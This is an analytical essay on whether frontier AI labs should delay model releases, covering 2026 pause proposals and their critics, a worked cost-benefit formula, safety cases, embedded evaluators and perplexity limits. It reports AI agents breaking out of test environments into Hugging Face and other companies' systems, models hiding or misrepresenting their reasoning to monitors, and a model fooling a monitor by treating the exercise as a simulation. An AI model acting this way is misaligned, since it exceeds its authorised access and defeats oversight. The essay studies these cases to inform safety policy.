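Critics questioned the sincerity of these calls from the start. In June, some accused Anthropic of using its pause proposal as cover for its coming share offering. Internazionale's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that OpenAI was also preparing a share offering when it asked for binding rules. A chief executive who warns that a product may soon escape human control is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

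Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a more careful version of this argument. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives push companies into a race to the bottom, and was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters, and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead, so Karpf did not want the industry to police itself.

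In June, Amodei had replied to the charge of hype by rejecting the idea that AI has a marketing problem. He argued that people worry about AI because they correctly see that its risks are real. The order of events partly supports him. Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025, and in January 2026 Amodei was already describing AI as an existential risk, though he still thought a slowdown impossible. His position on slowing down changed after the attack on Hugging Face, a public event that Anthropic did not cause. This does not refute Karpf's objection, because even a sincere leader can benefit from a rule that holds back his rivals.

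Others suspected that the large companies wanted rules their smaller rivals could not afford. When OpenAI asked California in August to add requirements to SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that regulation would protect the company from competitors. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, called it outrageous for the two leading American laboratories to ask for worldwide limits on the whole sector.

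Lehane answered that the rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. Amodei's threshold of computing power would have a similar effect. These limits would protect companies that stay small, but they would help much less with a challenger trying to reach the frontier. It would have to pay for tests, auditors and monitoring as soon as it crossed the threshold, before it had the revenue of an established laboratory. The expense may be justified, as it is for a new aircraft maker, but the companies proposing these rules are best able to afford it.

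OpenAI's changes of position that year also bear on the charge. In May it withdrew its support for an Illinois bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from liability, and endorsed mandatory outside safety audits instead (X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois*, 2026). In September Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI now backed some California bills it had earlier declined to endorse. The liability shield would have benefited OpenAI too, so a company interested only in excluding competitors would have had good reason to keep supporting it.

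The most common response to the July statement was "you could just stop". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked the signatories for begging the government to stop work they were doing themselves. Some critics within the industry, including at Google DeepMind, called the statement virtue signalling. The signatories' defenders replied that the statement asked for everyone to slow down at once, which no laboratory can bring about by itself. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, compared the statement to preparing for a storm that a forecaster considers 50% likely.

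That defence justifies the signatories' request, since no single company can build an international system for checking its rivals, but it does not explain why they offered so little themselves. The AI Daily Brief pointed out that the signatories included co-founders, chief scientists and a chief executive, who could have proposed a date or a first draft of the criteria. Several of them did so within months, and the plans of September and November partly answer the complaint.

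On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Altman had signed the same nonprofit's one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023. The new statement's signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that in February Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier promise to pause.

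Amodei's November essay comes closest to answering the signatories' charge of inconsistency. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company shows that responsible practices can succeed commercially so that others copy them to attract staff and customers. He partly accepts the charge, conceding that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In September, three months after Anthropic disclosed how much of its code Claude was writing, he wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Whether the strategy reduces danger depends on whether rivals copy Anthropic's precautions faster than its capabilities.

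### What the leaders gave up

Outsiders can't easily check a company's stated reasons, but they can see some of what it gives up. Those sacrifices are relevant here only if they are voluntary. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, so neither episode is much evidence of what the companies would have done by choice.

OpenAI has the clearer record of stopping work. It paused training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and shut down the research prototype involved. It also accepted a 20% computing overhead for new safety monitoring and decided not to charge customers for it, although it does not expect to make a profit before 2030. OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

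Several facts weaken these sacrifices as evidence. Both pauses followed failures in OpenAI's own systems, when carrying on unchanged would have been hard to defend. In August the company said it would delay its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released Astra less than four weeks later. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). A company short of computing power loses less by pausing if it can use the idle chips to serve customers. Even so, OpenAI stopped for two weeks and then again with no end date, which is more than any of its rivals is known to have done.

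Anthropic took a different view of the August pause, arguing that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It has since disclosed break-ins by its own models during outside security tests, which weakens that argument. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic afterwards moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Moving engineers off product work is a real sacrifice, but the company can decide which training is "non-essential" and pause only what it will miss least.

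Anthropic has also started to work with embedded evaluators and applies its speed limit to itself. Amodei says the company has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders would need figures to judge that claim, and working with embedded evaluators will do Anthropic little harm unless they report something it would have preferred to keep quiet.

Musk gave up nothing by agreeing. The employees who signed in July risked little, since their employers endorsed the statement, though 267 people still withheld their names. Some of their colleagues gave up more. Joe Benton left a safety team at Anthropic in September, the same week another researcher there resigned in protest. He wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take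 part in enormous harm.

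## The argument for delaying a release, premise by premise

The executives who want to hold models back rarely set out their reasoning in full. Applied to a single release, it has four premises:

1. Releasing the model could cause grave harm that nobody can undo.
2. The harm would arrive through the release, so holding the model back prevents it.
3. During the delay, the developer can find and repair faults and so reduce the expected harm.
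4. That reduction is worth more than the benefits people go without while they wait.

If all four premises are true, the developer should wait. This holds even if a disaster is unlikely, because a small chance of permanent harm can outweigh a large and nearly certain gain. A developer that waits too long loses revenue and keeps a useful tool from its customers for a while, but it can still release the model later, whereas releasing too early may cause harm it cannot undo.

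### Grave harm that nobody can undo

Some of the harm a released model causes cannot be undone. The company can reverse much of it by correcting bad advice, refunding customers or shutting off access, but it cannot recall an engineered disease or make stolen medical records secret again. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that by 2023 or 2024 Anthropic had seen that AI might one day produce biological weapons "that could threaten millions".

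People try to misuse released models. In September 2026, according to ABC News, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. A company can count only the attempts it notices, and a blocked attempt does not show what the person would have achieved.

The evidence on loss of control comes mainly from the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) were running in separate test environments and used an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of the evaluation group METR and the safety group Redwood Research. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.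 But Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. His figure of hundreds of billions of dollars refers to the damage that more capable agents with the same faults might do.

Sceptics object that this is extrapolation, since nobody has yet traced a disaster on that scale to a released model. Some researchers also think the word "rogue" overstates the independence of software that was pursuing a goal people had set. This second objection matters little here, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the software has aims of its own.

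In his June essay, Amodei answers the demand for proof by citing the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A developer that waits for a catastrophe before believing in one acts too late. But Amodei also used the difficulty of foresight to explain why Anthropic asked only for transparency laws in 2025. Rules written before anyone understood the risks might have imposed pointless work and missed the real danger. Delays have the same weakness, because a developer that cannot name the harm does not know what to test for. The premise is therefore stronger for cyberattacks and biological weapons than for dangers nobody has described.

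The premise is also true of only some releases. A new model adds danger only to the extent that it can do more than the models people already have. A routine update therefore adds very little, while the first model able to do something dangerous adds a lot, though other models may soon catch up. After the July attack, OpenAI expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

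### Harm that arrives before release

The claim that harm comes through release is largely correct for misuse by outsiders. Unless they steal the model, criminals outside the company can use it only once the developer sells access. Release also increases the number of people who can use the model from a few thousand employees to perhaps hundreds of millions of strangers.

Between July and September 2026, however, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' systems during testing rather than during customer use.

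OpenAI's case, the July attack on Hugging Face, was the most serious. The models also entered OpenAI's own research systems. Most of the activity came from the research prototype, which OpenAI (2026) described as internal-only. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed early signs in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much those signs mattered.

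Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In a separate case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

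Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during security tests in May, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). It stopped each time once it recognised that the company was real. Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, said the same security problems had led to incidents with other developers' models. Meta's models had also entered real systems before deployment, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

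The full number of incidents is unclear. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them by late September. That total is a poor guide to severity. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as bad as its four known cases.

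Careless setup could explain Anthropic's incidents more easily than what happened at OpenAI. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's environment had no direct internet access, and the models got out by exploiting previously undiscovered software flaws.

The tests also lacked protections that customers' versions have, because developers remove safeguards to measure the most a model can do. When OpenAI later re-created the conditions, it found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the company's three main incidents. A model under test can therefore be more dangerous than the same model on sale. This complicates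 the argument for delay, because developers would spend the delay testing, and more testing means more runs without safeguards. Waiting is safer only if the developer can contain its tests.

On 24 November Axios reported that the problem had grown, citing more than two dozen sources (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources described internal models far more powerful than anything on sale, which researchers had found difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources were anonymous and the report gave no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the failures were.

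A spokesperson for Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. OpenAI had already accepted much of this in August, when it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

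A halt limited to products would therefore have prevented none of the intrusions of 2026. Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals is still a good reason for such a halt, but it would not restrict internal use. To address loss of control, a halt also has to set conditions on internal use, such as isolated test environments, constant monitoring and somebody with the authority to stop a run.

OpenAI has adopted some of these conditions. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, if it had been running in July. But one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the worst of that company's incidents, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the whole exercise was a simulation.

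### What testing can find

Developers have repaired some faults during a delay. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI gave some staff access to the model, and it failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

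Anthropic reports that in a simulation of its worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced what it calls biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. These results support the premise, but 30% is still a high rate for a severely harmful action. The newer models also misbehaved only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is unsure how they would act in a real system.

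The main objection is that many faults appear only in use. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that theory is a poor guide to what happens in practice, so developers should release weaker systems first and learn from them. Mistakes would then happen while the harm was still tolerable, nobody would have only "one shot to get it right", and people and governments would have time to adapt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* repeats the argument and calls the method iterative deployment.

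OpenAI's view depends on how it expects AI to develop. If one sudden leap separated harmless systems from powerful ones, developers would learn little from the harmless ones and would have to treat every system with great caution. OpenAI says it once thought this way, and cites its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, as an example. It now expects a continuous series of improvements, in which people learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Zvi quotes and criticises this account in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

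Testing before release can miss faults. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's internal checks and then failed in hospitals. Anthropic had a similar experience in 2026, when it found misconduct more severe than its pre-release audits had revealed. The audits missed it because Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It has since added such a test, but expects that other gaps remain.

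This objection is strong against a long, closed period of testing followed by a launch to everybody, but much weaker against delay as such. Limited use by OpenAI's own staff exposed the faults in its long-running model, so discovering faults in use does not always require a public release. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* pointed out that the case for a gradual transition does not support developing AI at full speed. A company that wants to learn from each system has to leave enough time between systems to do so. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argues that OpenAI was already following the gradual approach it now recommends when it released GPT-2 in steps.

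Gradual deployment also works only for mistakes that people can survive and correct. A developer can release a chatbot, see that it gives bad legal advice and fix it, but releasing a model is not a sensible way to find out whether it will help someone start an epidemic. Developers need to look for irreversible harms before release, even if they leave many ordinary faults for early users to find. OpenAI itself now says that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, and that developers must combine testing with monitoring and the ability to withdraw access.

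Tests may also become less informative as models become more capable. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them. An extra month of testing reveals little if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

Other critics accept that testing helps but think it focuses on the wrong thing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risk. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever any one company does, so making one model safe or keeping it from the public does not protect anyone from the others. Better-defended computer networks and faster detection of disease outbreaks would help against all of them, including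 stolen and open-weight models.

The July attack gives this view some support. After OpenAI's containment failed, Hugging Face's own security staff detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems. They were already investigating it with open-source models when OpenAI got in touch.

Resilience takes time to build, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide that time. But a delay makes society more resilient only if people outside the company use the time. A hospital cannot prepare for an attack it has not heard of, so the developer would have to warn those at risk or give security teams early access to the model. For cyberattacks, a restricted release may therefore achieve more than a complete halt. Resilience also cannot help with a harm that nobody survives.

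### What people lose by waiting

Amodei has a personal reason to take the harm of delay seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during any delay. For example, if a model led to a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, each month's delay in the drug would result in more than 8,000 additional deaths.

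But delaying the model's release by a month may not delay the drug by a month. Amodei writes that new medicines typically take seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval system, and he expects AI to overload that system with candidates unless governments reform it. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, those from a model released a month later may just join the queue later, and patients would get most of the drugs on the same date. If regulators accepted computer simulation in place of some animal and human tests, as Amodei proposes, the queue would shrink, and a delay in releasing the model would delay treatment by almost as long. Kapoor and colleagues also want faster drug testing. The better those reforms work, the more patients would lose if a model that is good at biology were held back.

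People also keep their existing models during a delay, so they lose only the new model's improvement over the best existing one. That improvement may be large for a drug designer and negligible for someone drafting emails.

Some of a model's benefits can reach the public without its release. Mills notes that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can use the result without access to the model. Companies could also share designs for drugs or materials while withholding the models that produced them. Sharing results this way reduces what the public loses in a release halt, but it leaves the company to choose whose problems get attention, and it relies on the kind of internal use that caused trouble in 2026.

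Delaying a release can also reduce safety. OpenAI argues that security teams need advanced models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and withholding a model from everyone includes withholding it from those teams. Kapoor and colleagues give examples of caution that protects existing arrangements rather than people, such as bans on legal advice from AI. A delay can easily turn into that kind of caution if no condition is set for ending it.

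### A worked comparison

An invented example shows how the four premises combine. Suppose a release is worth $100 million a month to the company and its customers together, but has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. Testing would halve that chance to 1%.

Testing reduces the expected harm from $1 billion (2% of $50 billion) to $500 million (1% of $50 billion), saving $500 million on average. Each month of waiting costs $100 million, so a delay of up to five months costs no more than it saves.

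In general, the longest delay that pays is

*d* = (*p* × *r* × *H*) ÷ *b*

where *p* is the chance of harm without testing, *r* is the share of that chance which testing removes, *H* is the cost of the harm and *b* is the monthly value of the release. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected saving | Longest delay that pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | 5 months |
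| Release worth $500 million a month | $500 million | 1 month |
| Chance of harm 0.2% instead of 2% | $50 million | About 2 weeks |
| Harm costs $500 billion | $5 billion | 50 months |
| Testing removes a tenth of the risk, not half | $100 million | 1 month |

A five-month delay breaks even, but the best delay is usually shorter. With these figures, another month of testing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of harm by at least 0.2 percentage points. Suppose testing lowers the chance by 0.5 points in the first month, 0.3 in the second, 0.15 in the third and 0.05 in the fourth. The third month saves an expected $75 million but costs $100 million, so the developer should release after two months.

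The calculation should also include the risk of testing itself. If each month of tests carried a 0.1% chance of an accident costing $50 billion, waiting would cost an extra $50 million a month in expected losses, and the longest worthwhile delay would drop from five months to a little over three. The answer would also change depending on what rivals release in the meantime.

A company that counts only its own gains and losses will stop testing sooner. Say it receives half the monthly value, $50 million, and would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage because its liability is limited or it would go bankrupt first. Testing then saves it $50 million, the same amount it loses by waiting a month, so it has no financial reason to wait longer than that. The best delay for society is four months longer, which is an argument for having someone other than the company decide.

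All of this assumes that somebody knows the probabilities. For a new kind of model, informed people might put the initial chance of harm anywhere from 0.01% to 10%. With the other figures unchanged, the longest worthwhile delay then ranges from less than a day to 25 months, and the formula cannot settle a disagreement of that size. Testing may also reveal which estimate is closer. A developer that learns the chance is near 10% can call off the release before it does any damage. This favours a short delay with informative tests, but gives little support to a long one in which nobody learns anything.

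The calculation is even less reliable when the possible harm is extinction. Suppose someone values each of eight billion lives at $1 million and ignores everyone who would have been born later. Extinction then costs $8 quadrillion. A delay that reduced its probability by one in a million would save $8 billion on average, enough to justify waiting 80 months. No test can detect a change of one in a million, so the result depends entirely on a guess. If someone also guessed that the delay would raise the chance of extinction by one in a million, perhaps by holding up a defence against a pandemic, the two guesses would cancel out, and a larger guess at the added risk would favour release.

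Averages are also a poor guide to a loss that can happen only once. An insurer can balance one bad year against many good ones, and a company that causes $50 billion of damage can at least compensate some of the victims. After extinction, there would be nobody to compensate and no later gains to offset the loss. Altman's condition at the UN requires a strong case, before a model is trained, that people will keep control. It treats a 0.1% risk of catastrophe as no more acceptable than a 10% risk. Applying it doesn't require averaging outcomes or putting a price on human survival, but someone still has to judge whether the developer's case is strong enough.

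## What would count as assurance that a model is safe to release

The proposals made since 2023 to hold models back "until safe" rely on four standards of proof. Each standard can let a dangerous model through or hold back one that would have done little harm.

| Standard | Who decides | Evidence needed | How a dangerous model could pass | How an acceptable model could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
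| Safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Outside experts who audit shared protocols | Proof that the developer followed the protocols | The protocols overlook a risk | Experts go on disagreeing |
| Passing tests in named risk areas | An outside tester, with a government able to block release | Test results in each area | The danger lies in another area, or the tests do not bring it out | The tests overstate what real users could do |
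| An accepted safety case | A reviewer | A written argument with supporting evidence | The reviewer relies on facts that only the developer can check | The reviewer keeps asking for more evidence |
| Staying under a capability limit | Not settled | A measured score | The score misses important abilities | A harmless model crosses the limit |

Courts generally avoid putting a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", but suppose it means 95% certainty. A developer who was 95% sure that a model would not cause a catastrophe would be accepting a 5% chance of one, which is fifty times the 0.1% that Altman called unacceptable at the UN. If the phrase instead means that no informed person has a serious doubt, no frontier model would pass, because researchers disagree about the risks of all of them.

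Tests in named areas are more definite. For biological weapons, a tester might give planning tasks to two groups of people with basic scientific training, one with the model and one with only the internet, and compare their scores. Somebody still has to decide how large a gap is too large, and Amodei's June proposal left that decision to the government. The result also depends on whether the tester leaves the model's filters and refusals on, as they would be for an ordinary customer, or switches them off to see what a criminal could do after getting round them.

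### How a company's framework leads to a release

Most large developers already apply their own standards, which they publish as safety frameworks. These set out in advance which abilities the developer considers dangerous and how it will respond if a model has them. A release decision under such a framework has four steps.

1. The company sets a capability threshold. In the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The "Critical" level above it covers abilities that would open up entirely new routes to severe harm.
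2. Staff evaluate the model against the threshold. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its thresholds, so that a model does not cross one unnoticed between two rounds of tests.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, or may have, the company adds safeguards. These include training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, banning abusive users and protecting the weights from theft.
4. Senior people sign off. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body has to find the safety case adequate.

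A model that stays below every threshold goes straight from the second step to the fourth, so a faulty evaluation can let a company skip the safeguards altogether. Companies have sometimes allowed for this risk. Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI, with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, applied their stricter biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was a sensible response to an unclear result, but both companies had the safeguards ready. Caution requires a much greater sacrifice when nobody has invented the safeguard, because the only alternative is to keep the model off the market.

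OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both committed in writing not to release some models, though each company judges its own compliance. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI may adjust these requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without such safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework allows outside release of a model that has reached a critical level only after the governance body accepts its safety case. It requires the same review for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

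Anthropic's policy once contained the firmest promise of the three, but in February 2026 the company withdrew its commitment to pause. It now relies more on risk reports, in which it assesses the danger from its models, and on outside reviews of those reports.

One such review concerned a threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic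 risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but didn't disclose how close that estimate was to two.

### Safety cases

The simplest argument in a safety case is that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model would not attempt it, and both claims are much harder to support.

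Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an assessment at OpenAI built around an argument of this kind. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers. It will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's own staff use the model, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The answers depend on one another; for example, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if nobody could have detected subversion.

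A well-argued safety case can still rest on a false premise. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Monitors read a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of bad intent. Developers therefore try not to reward or punish a model for what its reasoning contains, because it might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it goes on to do. Anthropic accidentally trained on the content of the reasoning in this way in about 8% of training episodes, and it was at least the second independent incident of this kind. A reviewer who accepted written reasoning as evidence of Mythos Preview's intentions without knowing about the error would have thought the safety case stronger than it was.

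METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a partial model for how outsiders might judge a safety case. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and other internal material. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and expected the company to revise its public report as the two had discussed. Outside review can therefore improve a safety case if the developer cooperates. When METR reviewed an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4, it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust and warned that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

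### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators depend less on what the company chooses to share. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He wants them to report incidents and to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators not to own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to leave out confidential details.

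On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR had kept the right to disclose such redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe.

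METR's evaluators spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One evaluator had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Even an unpaid evaluator can depend on companies for the access it needs to do its work, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

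OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work, but welcomed the choice of assessors.

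In September Altman promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six-week pilot is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must tell the company before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

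Limits on publication matter as much as limits on access. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will not see them.

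Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delaying publication is standard practice for security flaws, because publicising one too early helps attackers. But if a model is about to go on sale, the delay could last until after the launch.

Under the published terms, no evaluator can halt a training run or block a release. METR can publish its findings, and Transluce can complain to the board committee, but if either became convinced just before a launch that a model was dangerous, the company's leaders would still decide whether to release it. A bank supervisor, by contrast, works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business.

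### Perplexity as a limit

A capability limit would stop developers at an agreed score, which would avoid arguments about whether each model is safe. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed basing such limits on perplexity and other measurements.

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, usually a word or part of one. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Suppose a short passage contains four fragments, and two models assign these probabilities to the correct ones:

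| | Probabilities of the correct fragments | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50%, 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.04 | 2.83 |
| Model B | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 2.00 |

The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct fragment, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Model B has a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely fragments. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid developers from training a model that scored below an agreed figure.

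According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Over a passage of 100 fragments, that change makes the correct text about ten billion times more probable.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss because loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to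 o3's 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Suppose the developer of Model B in the example above trains it to give the last fragment a probability of 1% instead of 50%. Its perplexity rises to 5.3, far worse than Model A's, although it predicts everything else as well as before. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity but may be extremely capable. They think auditors would notice anything so crude, but might struggle to decide whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

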